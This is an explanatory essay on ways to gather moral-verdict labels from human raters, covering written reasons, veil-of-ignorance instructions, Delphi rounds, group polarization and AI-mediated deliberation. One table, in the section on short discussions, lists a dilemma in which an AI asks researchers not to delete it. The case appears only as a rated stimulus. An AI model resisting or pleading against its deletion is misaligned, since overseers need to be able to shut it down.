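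None of these participants had to write out a reason before giving a verdict, so the experiments don't show what that would do. Thinking about reasons can lead people to choices they like less afterwards. In 1993 Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students pick a poster to take home, and those who had first analyzed their reasons for liking or disliking the posters were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. People may give too much weight to the considerations that are easier to put into words. A labeling project can check for this by asking raters weeks later whether they still accept their verdicts.

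### Objections to the model

In 2020 Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin argued that the CNI model doesn't measure what its developers say it does. A general preference for inaction can come from a norm, "first, do no harm," so the model may count some norm-based verdicts as reluctance to act. Norms that require help also tend to be weaker than norms that forbid harm. When Baron and Goodwin asked people which option a moral rule favored in these cases, many gave a different answer from the one built into the model.

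Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, concede that inaction can follow from a norm and that some of their labels were misleading. But they say the model's N parameter describes a pattern in people's answers rather than their thinking. It measures how differently people respond to actions that cause harm and actions that prevent it. They add that the model can detect a difference in strength between the two kinds of norm, because that difference affects the preference for inaction.

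This reply saves the model by making its claims more modest. A higher N means that raters became more likely, for whatever reason, to reject actions that directly harm someone and to approve of actions that directly protect someone. It doesn't mean that they thought harder about moral rules. Ng and colleagues interpret their own result this way. The effect remained when they removed five questionable cases and when they calculated the three values by another method, but it was much smaller in both checks.

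Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, raise a different problem with the CNI model. The model assumes that consequences decide the answer whenever they influence it at all, so it can't represent someone who feels torn between saving five people and not killing one. It also assumes that consequences influence people equally often whether the benefit is several lives or relief from mild discomfort.

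Their extension lets people skip a dilemma they can't decide. When norms and consequences favor different options, a person may notice the conflict. If she resolves it, she follows the consequences with probability C / (C + N). With a C of 0.3 and an N of 0.6, she does so a third of the time. If she can't resolve it, she skips the case. They also rewrote the cases to meet another of Baron and Goodwin's objections. In some of the original cases, participants had to overrule a colleague or a superior, and might have refused for fear of a quarrel. In the new versions, an assistant has chosen the action believing that the participant wants it, so participants can reverse the choice without defying anyone.

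Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found that people felt more conflicted in some kinds of cases than in others, which the CNI model can't represent. They recommend letting people opt out of difficult dilemmas. Labeling projects that require written justifications have an extra reason to allow this, since a rater who feels torn but has to pick a side may write a confident defense of an almost random choice.

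### Reasons from paid raters

In 2016 Tyler McDonnell, Matthew Lease and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and to copy out the passage that supported each judgment. Across about 10,000 judgments, the labels became more reliable, and experienced workers took almost no extra time. But those workers could find their reasons on the page. A rater choosing which of two patients should get a kidney can highlight the fact that decided the case for her, such as one patient's nine years on the waiting list, but that doesn't explain why it mattered more than the other patient's life expectancy.

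A 50-word written explanation probably takes over a minute to type, and a rater could answer at least six simple kidney questions in that time. Telling raters in advance that they will have to explain a few randomly chosen verdicts adds much less time. In the third experiment by Ng and colleagues, people who expected to explain themselves spent about 22 minutes on the 48 dilemmas, less than a minute more than those who relied on their gut reactions.

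Some raters will quit rather than write, and this can change the labels even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 of 100 raters accept the governor's new districts and 50 reject them. If five of those who accept and 15 of those who reject leave when they see the text box, acceptance among the remaining 80 rises from 50% to 56%. To detect this, the project can ask everyone a few ordinary questions before mentioning the writing, then compare the answers of those who stayed with those of the raters who left.

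Written reasons can reveal mistakes. If a rater writes that she chose Patient A because he had waited longer, when in fact Patient B had, the project can show her the case again. The project should be cautious about giving extra weight to labels with well-written reasons, because this would favor educated raters and native speakers. It should also let raters say that they can't explain a verdict. Otherwise, many people who condemn Julie and Mark, the siblings in Haidt's story, would have to invent a reason or give up a verdict they still believe.

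Raters can now have a chatbot write their reasons. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers used a language model when asked to summarize a text. In a follow-up that year, the share was about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to use one, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. These figures come from summarizing, where a chatbot saves a lot of work, and from a time when chatbots were much weaker, so they may be a poor guide to how many raters would use one to explain moral verdicts today.

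If a rater decides for herself and has a chatbot write the explanation, the label is still her own, but the explanation is poor evidence of her thinking. If she copies the chatbot's verdict too, the project has paid for an AI label and recorded it as a human one. Such labels could make raters seem to agree more than they do, since language models tend to give the same answer to dilemmas that divide people.

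Raters have less reason to use a chatbot if they only have to write one sentence instead of a paragraph. The project can also ask a rater a follow-up question that changes a detail of the case, such as whether her verdict would be the same if the governor's map had hurt his own party. She could paste that question into a chatbot too, however. Comparing each rater's verdicts on divisive cases with those of popular chatbots may reveal suspicious matches, but some people will sincerely agree with a chatbot, so a match is a reason to talk to the rater before discarding her labels.

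## Veil-of-ignorance and impartial-observer instructions

A rater who has to give reasons can still side with the people in the case who resemble her. To prevent this, a project can ask her to judge as if she didn't know which of those people she would be. John Rawls made the idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own class, race, sex, talents and religion. They want to do well for themselves, but they can't tailor the rules to their own advantage because they don't know which rules would favor them.

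Rawls's veil hides both personal facts and facts about the society, such as its wealth and population. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, distinguish this thick veil from the thin one most later writers use, which hides only personal facts. A labeling project needs the thin veil, because nobody can judge a case without knowing what happens in it.

### The dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi

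People behind the veil still need a way to choose. Rawls expected them to pick the rules under which the worst-off person does best, a strategy called maximin. The economist John Harsanyi had described a similar thought experiment in 1955 and expected people to pick the rules with the highest average well-being. For n people with levels of well-being u₁ to uₙ, the two rules are:

Harsanyi: maximize (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

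Rawls: maximize min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Suppose one policy leaves four people with 10, 6, 6 and 2 units of well-being, and another leaves them with 5, 5, 5 and 4. Harsanyi's rule favors the first policy because its average is higher, at 6 units rather than 4.75. Rawls's rule favors the second because the worst-off person gets 4 units rather than 2.

Neuman (2026) explains in *Justice After Identity* that Harsanyi's answer follows if people have an equal chance of being anyone and want the best expected result. But people behind Rawls's thick veil have no probabilities to calculate with. Rawls's rule, oddly, ignores everything above the minimum, so it can't distinguish 5, 5, 5 and 4 from 50, 50, 50 and 4. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) cites the economist Kenneth Arrow among the critics who asked how anyone could know that all rational people would accept either principle.

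Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to choose a principle for distributing income. According to *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), the options were to maximize the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a cap on inequality. Most groups chose the average with a guaranteed minimum, and none chose Rawls's principle, which is to maximize the lowest income. Paulo and Pölzler think this tells us only a little about Rawls's own argument, because the experiment hid the students' future incomes but not their sex or race. The students also knew the odds of landing in each income class.

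### Experiments that favored the greater number

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) applied the veil of ignorance to single dilemmas instead of whole societies. Across seven experiments with 6,261 people, they found that reasoning behind the veil made people's later choices more outcome-based.

Participants first imagine that they have an equal chance of being any of the six people whose lives are at stake in the footbridge case: the five on the track and the large stranger. If the bystander pushes the stranger, the other five survive, so each participant has a 5/6 chance of living. If the bystander does nothing, only the stranger survives, and the chance is 1/6. Participants say whether, purely for their own sake, they would want the bystander to push. Then they read the ordinary footbridge case and judge whether pushing is right.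 People who had done the exercise approved of pushing more often than people who went straight to the ordinary case.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in a medical dilemma, a policy choice about driverless cars and a decision about real donations. In the donation experiment, people could give $200 to a charity in India, where it could cure two people of blindness, or to an American charity (Marketplace, 2020).

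The exercise makes people do arithmetic and imagine other people's situations, either of which might have changed their verdicts. To test this, the researchers gave a comparison group the same exercise with unfair odds. In a case where a car could save nine pedestrians by killing its only passenger, the veil group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, and the comparison group a 9 in 10 chance. The veil group still approved of sacrificing the passenger more often. Huang and colleagues conclude that the impartial odds caused the effect. However, the comparison group had just worked out that the sacrifice would probably kill them, which may have lowered their approval and widened the gap.

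Members of the same team tried the method in 2020, when American hospitals feared running out of ventilators. In their case, a 65-year-old reaches the hospital moments before a 25-year-old, only one ventilator is left, and whoever gets it will live to 80. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient can expect 7.5 more years of life if the doctor follows "first come, first served," and 27.5 if the younger patient gets the ventilator. In the first study, of 414 people, 66% of those who had done the veil exercise accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of the others. In the second study, which analyzed 1,256 people, the figures were 61% and 53%.

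The second study also compared age groups. Without the exercise, 33% of people aged 60 or over accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with about 65% of people aged 18 to 30 (a figure implied by the reported odds ratios). After the exercise, 62% of the older group accepted it, and age no longer made a detectable difference. This is good evidence that the veil reduced a self-serving bias. Paulo and Pölzler had recommended checking whether the link between people's verdicts and their own age, sex or income gets weaker behind the veil.

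However, the result rests on only 110 people aged 60 or over. Younger people's views hardly changed, so the groups converged because older people adopted the younger people's view. If younger people had also been defending their own interests, we might have expected the groups to converge on a view somewhere between the two.

What people want for themselves also differs from what they think is right. Behind the veil, 77% of participants in the second study wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator, but only 61% went on to call this choice morally acceptable. A project that used the first answer as a moral label would be recording what people prefer when they don't know which patient they will be, rather than what they consider moral.

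### Experiments that favored the worst-off

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues found that people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off. They recruited 2,508 people for five studies and analyzed the answers of the 2,101 who passed their checks. Each participant joined a game in which four players harvested trees from fields of different richness and earned a bonus for every tree. The other three players were bots, although in most of the studies participants believed the bots were people.

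Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. The assistant could "collect as many trees as possible," which meant helping players in rich fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. The veil group chose before learning which field was theirs, and the control group chose afterwards.

The table shows how the veil changed the odds of choosing to help the worst-off. The last column converts each odds ratio into percentages, assuming that half of the control group made that choice.

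| Study | What was new | Odds ratio | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 9.3 | 90% |
| 2 | More participants | 2.6 | 72% |
| 3 | A game played in real time | 2.2 | 69% |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | 82% |
| 5 | The principles had only the labels A and B | No reliable effect | |

The first study was small, and its 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 37.6, so studies 2 and 3 are better guides to the size of the effect. Study 5 was small too and could have missed a modest effect. But its result may also mean that the veil works partly because the word "disadvantaged" makes the stakes clear. A project that uses a veil should therefore vary the names of the options, as it would any other wording.

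Weidinger and colleagues also tested reflective endorsement by giving each participant a new random field after the harvest and asking which principle they would choose now. The most informative answers came from people who had benefited from their principle but would now lose by it. In study 2, 66% of those in the veil group who had chosen to help the worst-off kept that principle, compared with 30% in the control group. Among those who had chosen to maximize the harvest, only 29% in the veil group and 33% in the control group kept theirs. The veil therefore didn't make people stick to whichever principle they had chosen.

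The gap between 66% and 30% probably overstates the veil's effect on any one person. The control participants in this comparison knew they were in poor fields when they chose to help the worst-off. Many of them presumably chose out of self-interest and dropped the principle when it no longer benefited them. The veil group would have included fewer such people from the start. The second choice was also hypothetical and came only minutes after the first, so participants gave up nothing by standing by a principle. In studies 4 and 5, the veil made no reliable difference to endorsement.

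### Why the same device has opposite effects

In the footbridge case, somebody dies whatever the bystander does, so the worst outcome is the same under both options. Maximin therefore favors neither, and people can compare only the number of survivors. In the harvesting game, the worst-off player does better under one principle than the other, so people who want to protect the worst-off can easily choose that principle.

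The stated odds matter too. Huang and colleagues gave people exact chances and asked what they wanted for themselves, which encourages them to calculate an average. Paulo and Pölzler suggest that people who don't know the odds may fear the worst. They also consider the footbridge case in a society of 1,000 people, where each person has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being one of the five and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the stranger. A policy of pushing then raises each person's chance of survival by 0.4 percentage points instead of 67, and people might give that up for the assurance that nobody will push them off a bridge.

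"Equal odds" can mean an equal chance of being each person or an equal chance of being in each role, and no set of odds is neutral between the two. If a car must kill either one passenger or nine pedestrians, an equal chance of being any of the ten people gives a 90% chance of being a pedestrian. In *Moral Decision Making*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) argue for even odds that don't appeal to self-interest. Giving each role a 50% chance would achieve this, since participants would be equally likely to survive either way, but it would give the one passenger as much weight as all nine pedestrians together.

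The options offered also limit what an experiment can find. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose a mixed principle, maximizing the average while guaranteeing a minimum, which Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) added a maximin option to a driverless-car case with one passenger and three pedestrians. The table gives each person's chance of survival.

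| Option | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| Save the most people | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74.5% | 1% |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 52% | 38% |

The 239 Italian participants first saw the percentages without knowing which belonged to the passenger and which to the pedestrians. Bruno and colleagues treated this as Rawls's thick veil and expected it to favor maximin. They then revealed the roles, but not which one the participant had, as a version of Harsanyi's thin veil. Contrary to their expectation, maximin was less common behind the thick veil, where 33% chose it and 64% chose to save the most people. Behind the thin veil, 42% chose maximin and 52% chose to save the most people. Knowing the roles may have made people think of the passenger as someone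 who deserved a chance. But everyone saw the thick veil first, so the order may have caused some of the change.

### Fairness or prudence

Rawls and Harsanyi both assume that people behind the veil choose in their own interest. Someone who protects the worst-off may therefore be guarding against the chance of being that person, in which case the label reflects her attitude to risk.

Weidinger and colleagues think fairness matters more than attitudes to risk. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political views. This comparison is biased toward fairness because people wrote their explanations after choosing, and anyone who has just helped the most disadvantaged can easily call that fair. Attitudes to risk were measured with a short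 questionnaire, which doesn't have this bias. Fairness also doesn't easily explain study 4, in which the veil still had an effect when participants knew that the only others who could lose were bots.

The driverless-car case gives better evidence that prudence doesn't fully explain participants' choices. When money is at stake, a cautious person may sensibly accept a lower average for a higher minimum. But here a participant either lives or dies, so only the overall chance of survival should matter to a purely selfish person. A third of Bruno's participants nevertheless chose maximin behind the thick veil, accepting a 52% chance of living instead of 74.5%. They either cared about how the risk was shared or didn't work out the averages.

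An experiment on sharing resources suggests that prudence does play some part in choices made behind a veil of ignorance. Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2013), in *Whose Impartiality?*, asked people to correct an unfair distribution. Observers with nothing to gain or lose proposed significantly fairer redistributions than people with a stake who chose behind a veil. Attitudes to risk partly explained why the veiled participants were less egalitarian.

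The dispute affects how much moral weight the verdicts deserve. *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* (Greene, Huang and Bazerman, 2022) argues that its findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. But its exercise tells people to be selfish and gives them equal odds of being each person affected, and Harsanyi derived a utilitarian conclusion from these same assumptions. A deontologist can admit that she would want the push if she might be any of the six people, and still deny that anyone may use the stranger as a means. A higher rate of approval also does not show greater concern for others, since Kahane and colleagues found no link between approval of sacrifices and impartial concern.

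### Neutral observers and other people's perspectives

Most raters have no stake in the cases they judge, so a project may not need a veil of ignorance and can instead tell them to judge as neutral third parties. The detached observers in the sharing experiment are the best evidence for this approach, but the experiment also shows how easily people lose their detachment. A third group, called involved spectators, redistributed other people's resources while holding a position in the unfair distribution themselves. They tended to favor people in the same position. Similarly, a rater who has waited for a kidney may favor patients with long waits.

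An instruction can't give raters the knowledge of an "ideal observer," a term used in the title of a working-paper version of the study by Aguiar and colleagues. In *The Moral High Ground*, Konow (2008) treats information as a separate factor. Using a model inspired by Adam Smith, he predicted that informed third parties would be unbiased and would tend to agree. He designed an experiment about real policy questions that varied people's roles and the relevant and irrelevant information they received. A labeling project can copy this design to learn whether its raters need more distance from a case or more facts about it.

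Raters can also imagine the case from each person's place in turn. Once Bruno and colleagues told participants which role they had, 72% of the pedestrians chose to save the most people, compared with 28% of the passengers. A project that always writes driverless-car cases from the passenger's point of view will collect very different labels from one that uses the pedestrian's. In other experiments, people praised cars that minimize deaths but preferred to buy one that protects its passenger. Martin and colleagues report that showing people every perspective removed this inconsistency between what they judged right and what they would choose.

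Martin's method combined taking each person's perspective with even odds of being each person, so it doesn't show that imagination alone would be enough. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary perspective-taking couldn't explain the effect of their veil-of-ignorance exercise. Asking a rater to consider each person's place takes little effort, but she may still give most weight to the person she finds easiest to imagine.

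### Language models behind a veil

*NormCoRe* adapts Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment to groups of AI agents. Such tests are appealing because a language model has no wealth or childhood of its own, whereas people can't forget a lifetime of being rich or poor. Neuman calls the result a possible "view from everywhere," but warns that the training text overrepresents educated and English-speaking people, and that later training may reward talk of fairness without changing the underlying judgments.

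Neuman proposes comparing a model's answers under several conditions: no assigned identity, a particular identity, a veil without odds, an equal chance of being each person, and odds proportional to group size. If the model shifts toward the highest average when given an equal chance, and toward the worst-off when given a veil without odds, it is responding to the structure of the problem as well as to the word "fairness." Neuman also suggests using invented groups, such as Orins and Belans, so the model can't rely on associations with real ones. Projects could also use invented groups with human raters who find it hard to ignore race or party.

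Models' answers, like people's, can depend on the options they are given. Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* that the models they tested did not share people's preferences about how to distribute resources. Some gave very different answers when they chose from a menu instead of proposing a distribution themselves.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, list the veil and the impartial spectator among several shortcuts an AI system could use to estimate what everyone affected would agree to. They judge how good an agreement is by multiplying the parties' gains. If two people would gain 9 and 1 units under one plan and 4 each under another, the first plan has the higher total (10 against 8) but the second has the higher product (16 against 9). This is a third answer to the question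 Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about, so someone will also need to choose the rule for a model that reasons behind a veil.

### Writing the instruction for raters

In the brother's tuition case, a project could tell raters to imagine an equal chance of being the brother, the sibling who might pay, or either of the sibling's two children. The designers make a moral decision when they choose these four people. If they add the sibling's spouse and two elderly parents who need support, the chance of being the brother falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 7.

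The instruction can also remove considerations that belong in the verdict. Suppose the sibling promised years ago to pay. Behind the veil, a selfish rater cares about the promise only if breaking it would leave someone worse off. A rater who thinks promises bind us for their own sake cannot apply that view in the exercise. The project can reduce this problem by using the exercise only as preparation, as Huang and colleagues did, and then asking for an ordinary moral verdict.

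Equal odds can even introduce the bias that the project is meant to remove. Suppose that 60% of the state's voters support the party that gains from the governor's new districts. A rater with an equal chance of being any voter has a 60% chance of gaining from the new map, so she has a self-interested reason to accept it. It would be better here to tell her that she doesn't know which party she will support, without giving odds.

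None of these experiments tested a veil-of-ignorance instruction on partisan disputes or on comparisons of chatbot replies, so a project should first try it on a random half of its raters. If the instruction shrinks the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' judgments on matched cases about governors, it has reduced a bias that most raters would reject.

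## Group discussion and anonymous rounds

In a group discussion, a rater can hear how a case looks to other people instead of having to imagine it, as she does behind a veil of ignorance. They may point out a fact she missed or question a reason she has never had to defend, but they may just make her feel outnumbered.

### Three procedures

In an open discussion, raters read a case, talk about it for a few minutes, and vote or agree on a verdict. The project records that verdict as the label. Nobody controls who speaks first or longest, and everyone knows who holds which view.

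Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect experts' forecasts. It replaces group discussion with written rounds. Each rater answers alone, usually with a reason. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, such as the median rating and the main reasons on each side, and the raters answer again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Loud or senior raters have less influence because the other raters don't know which answers are theirs.

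In structured deliberation, people do talk to each other, but the organizers control much more of the process. Participants first answer privately and read briefing materials with the relevant facts and the arguments on each side. They then meet in small mixed groups, where a moderator makes sure everyone gets to speak, and then answer privately again. This can be slow. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes public consultations that led to a new ten-variable American formula for allocating kidneys. Patients and doctors widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

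### Why groups move

The best reason to change a verdict after a discussion is a new argument. A rater may not have noticed, for example, that one kidney patient has waited two years longer than the other. But the arguments she hears depend on who is in her group. If four of its five members support the governor who redrew the voting districts, she will mostly hear reasons in his favor.

People also compare themselves with others. A rater who thinks she is unusually strict about lying may find that everyone in her group is just as strict, and become even stricter.

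A rater may conform because she takes the majority's view as evidence that she is wrong, in which case her private verdict should change too. Or she may go along with the majority to avoid an argument and keep her own opinion. The pressure to conform may also be stronger toward some verdicts than others. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) describes an experiment by Bostyn and Roets in which people moved toward norm-based verdicts when they learned that most others favored them, but did not move toward outcome-based verdicts when they learned that most others favored those.

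Finally, people in groups may feel less responsible for what they decide. Keshmirian reviews experiments in which people lied more in groups than alone. When asked why, they tended to say they felt less responsible, not that they wanted to help the other members.

### Convergence without reasons

The Delphi method removes some of these pressures, but its raters can still converge for no good reason. Suppose five raters score the governor's new districts from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and their answers are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. The coordinator reports only the median, which is 4, and each rater moves halfway toward it. The answers are now 2.5, 3, 4, 5 and 5.5. The gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 6 points to 3, although nobody has given a reason or learned anything about the case.

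This convergence isn't necessarily an improvement. If the question had a known answer of 4, the raters' average error would fall from 2 points to 1. If the answer were 7, the average error would stay at 3 points, because the moves toward 7 and away from it would cancel out. For a moral question, nobody can look up the answer to check whether the error fell. The project keeps the same label, because the median is still 4, but loses evidence of how much its raters disagreed.

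To find out whether reasons matter, the coordinator can send some raters only the numbers and others only the reasons. If the raters who see only the numbers converge just as much, they are probably following each other.

Group discussion can help when a problem has a right answer. According to ScienceAlert, Federico Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that groups were more accurate when they worked through a problem together than when the researchers pooled the members' first guesses. This is a good reason to let raters discuss the facts of a case, but it doesn't show that discussion will improve their moral verdicts.

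### Like-minded groups

Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, describes a tendency for groups to come out of discussion with a more extreme version of the view they started with, instead of moving toward the middle. "Polarization" here means that the group shifts further in one direction, not that it splits into two camps. For example, five people who mildly oppose the governor's map may all strongly oppose it after discussing it.

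In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie tested this with 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, report that even anonymous statements of personal opinion became more extreme after discussion, and more alike within the liberal and conservative groups. People were therefore not just going along with their group in public. A labeling project that measured only agreement within each group would see an improvement in both cities while the cities moved further apart. The study had only 63 participants, so it can't show how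 large the effect would be among other raters.

Similarly, juries tend to award punitive damages far higher than the amount their median member favored before the discussion, according to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*. A project that asks groups how severely someone should be punished may get harsher answers than its raters would give alone.

### Short discussions of divisive cases

In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) studied less like-minded groups at two large public events. At the first, in Buenos Aires, 3,288 people rated how acceptable four actions were, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. In groups of three, they then had two minutes per action to agree on a shared rating, or to write an X if they couldn't. Finally, they rated the actions privately again. The reported statistics imply that groups agreed about 73%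 of the time.

The table shows the average ratings, with their standard deviations, a measure of spread, in parentheses.

| Case | First private rating | Agreed group rating | Final private rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brother and sister have sex once | 2.3 (3.1) | 2.5 (2.7) | 3.0 (3.4) |
| Parents smother a crying baby to hide the family from soldiers | 4.1 (3.7) | 4.5 (2.8) | 4.6 (3.5) |
| A couple chooses an abortion at 20 weeks | 5.0 (3.9) | 4.6 (3.5) | 4.7 (4.2) |
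| Researchers delete an AI that asks them not to | 6.6 (3.4) | 7.2 (2.9) | 6.8 (3.7) |

In all four cases, the group ratings were less spread out than the first private ratings, partly because groups that couldn't agree gave no rating. But in three of the cases, the final private ratings were more spread out than the first. Researchers who recorded only the group ratings would have concluded that discussion had brought people's ratings closer together.

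Group members' average private rating became more extreme in 41.1% of discussions and more moderate in 42.5%, and stayed equally extreme in the rest. The moves toward the middle were larger, averaging 1.49 points compared with 1.11 for moves toward the extremes.

Groups were more likely to agree if the person with the middle rating was confident and the other two were not. Navajas and colleagues call these confident moderates "confident grays" and suggest that they act as mediators. They also had the most influence on the group's rating. But the middle person isn't always a moderate. In a group whose ratings are 0, 9 and 10, the middle rating is 9 and the average is 6.3, so following the middle person makes the group more extreme. A project shouldn't recruit confident moderates just to get more agreement, since this would bias the labels toward their views.

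Of those who began with an extreme view, 45.5% changed their private rating after the discussion, compared with 12.8% in a separate group of 98 students who rated the cases twice without discussing them. People also became more confident, even in groups that failed to agree.

### Groups and outcome-based verdicts

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, tested whether groups judge differently from individuals. In each case, someone breaks a moral norm to benefit more people. In one, a journalist hides evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs.

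In the first experiment, 73 people in groups of four or five privately rated 16 cases from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). They then discussed eight of the cases for up to three minutes each, agreed on a rating, and rated all 16 privately again. The average rating for the discussed cases rose from about 4.0 in the first private round to 4.25 in the groups, so the groups' verdicts were slightly more outcome-based. When people rated the cases alone again, their ratings were no different from their first ones.

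The second experiment, with 70 people on video calls, had less clear results. The average was 3.87 in the first private round, 4.11 for the groups and 4.01 in the second private round. Groups gave reliably more outcome-based judgments than individuals had in the first round, but the second private average did not differ reliably from either of the others. Some of the shift may have lasted, but the experiment was too small to tell.

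Keshmirian and colleagues think that groups approve of breaking norms more often than individuals do because discussion makes it less stressful. People in the second experiment reported less stress after the group round. However, their stress fell even further in the second private round, even though their verdicts did not become more outcome-based. They may also have become less stressed because they got used to the dilemmas, which can't be ruled out because nobody rated them repeatedly without a discussion.

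A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, separated the same three influences as the CNI model. It found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but no less sensitive to norms and no less reluctant to act. This suggests that discussion does not mainly make people more comfortable with breaking norms, since we would expect that to lower their sensitivity to norms.

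A project can't avoid the shift by replacing the raters with a panel of language models. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) found a similar shift when models discussed dilemmas in groups, although the mechanisms appeared to differ.

### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, a structured discussion that ends with private answers instead of a group verdict. Colorado Politics (2026) describes one in which support among Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many had worried that these immigrants didn't pay taxes and might commit crimes. During the discussions, they learned that the immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates.

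If someone favored deportation because of a mistaken belief about crime and changes their mind after learning the facts, they have corrected their view by their own standards. But the organizers chose which facts to present, so a project that copies this method should have people on both sides of an issue approve the briefing before participants read it.

Sunstein (2000) notes that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarize, and credits the briefing materials. The groups are also mixed, unlike those in Colorado, so the comparison doesn't show whether the materials or the mix matters more. Discussion can go wrong in other ways even when groups are mixed and have briefing materials. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, distinguish polarization from homogenization, in which members' views become more alike, and domination, in which the group moves toward the views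 of its more privileged members. A project can check for domination by comparing each group's final average with the first answers of its most educated members.

### AI-written group statements

Deliberative polls need moderators and a lot of time. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried using a language model as a mediator instead. In groups of about five, people in the UK privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and picked the best in a simulated election. Members ranked these and criticized the winner, and the system wrote a revised version.

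Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and could earn a bonus, so professionals might have done better.

People can endorse a statement without changing their minds, because it may describe the disagreement fairly or be vague enough for both sides to accept. Tessler and colleagues therefore also asked for people's own positions before and after the session. They measured agreement in each group as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group that split four to one scored 60. The average rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person switching sides changes the score by up to 40 points, so this rise equals about one switch to the majority side in every five groups.

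People's own reports also suggest most views didn't change much. Participants said their view hadn't changed in 60.3% of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30.1%. Yet in about two-thirds of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. A project that treated these endorsements as changed verdicts would greatly overstate the effect of the discussion.

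Mediation still seems to have had some effect. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. Participants' views converged by a similar amount in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, also used the system. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert testimony, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may produce a well-written statement that repeats it.

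*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay about the system, also warns that the predictions of how members will rank the drafts may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, so a seemingly fair election could favor people who do. The designers also have to choose how to combine the rankings. An earlier version of the system could give everyone's preferences equal weight or consider only the most dissatisfied member. Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed over much the same choice.

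### Organizing the discussion

A project that uses group discussion should collect each rater's private verdict before and after the discussion, because the group's verdict alone doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Raters should also judge some cases twice without discussing them. Otherwise, researchers may mistake ordinary noise, or the effect of rereading a case, for an effect of the discussion.

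The first answers are worth keeping even if the final ones become the labels, because they are the only independent ones. Raters who have talked to each other may repeat the same mistake, so their answers contain less information than the same number of separate answers. For n raters in groups of m, the equivalent number of independent raters is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same group. With 100 raters in groups of five and a ρ of 0.5, the project effectively has 33 raters.

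The groups should be mixed, especially on partisan questions, where raters may already use their reasoning to defend their side. A lone conservative among four liberals may give in or stay silent, so each side should probably have at least two people. The project can also give the same case to several groups with different mixes. If the private verdicts in mostly liberal and mostly conservative groups move toward the same answer, that is better evidence than agreement within any one group. Another private verdict a few weeks later would show whether the change lasted.

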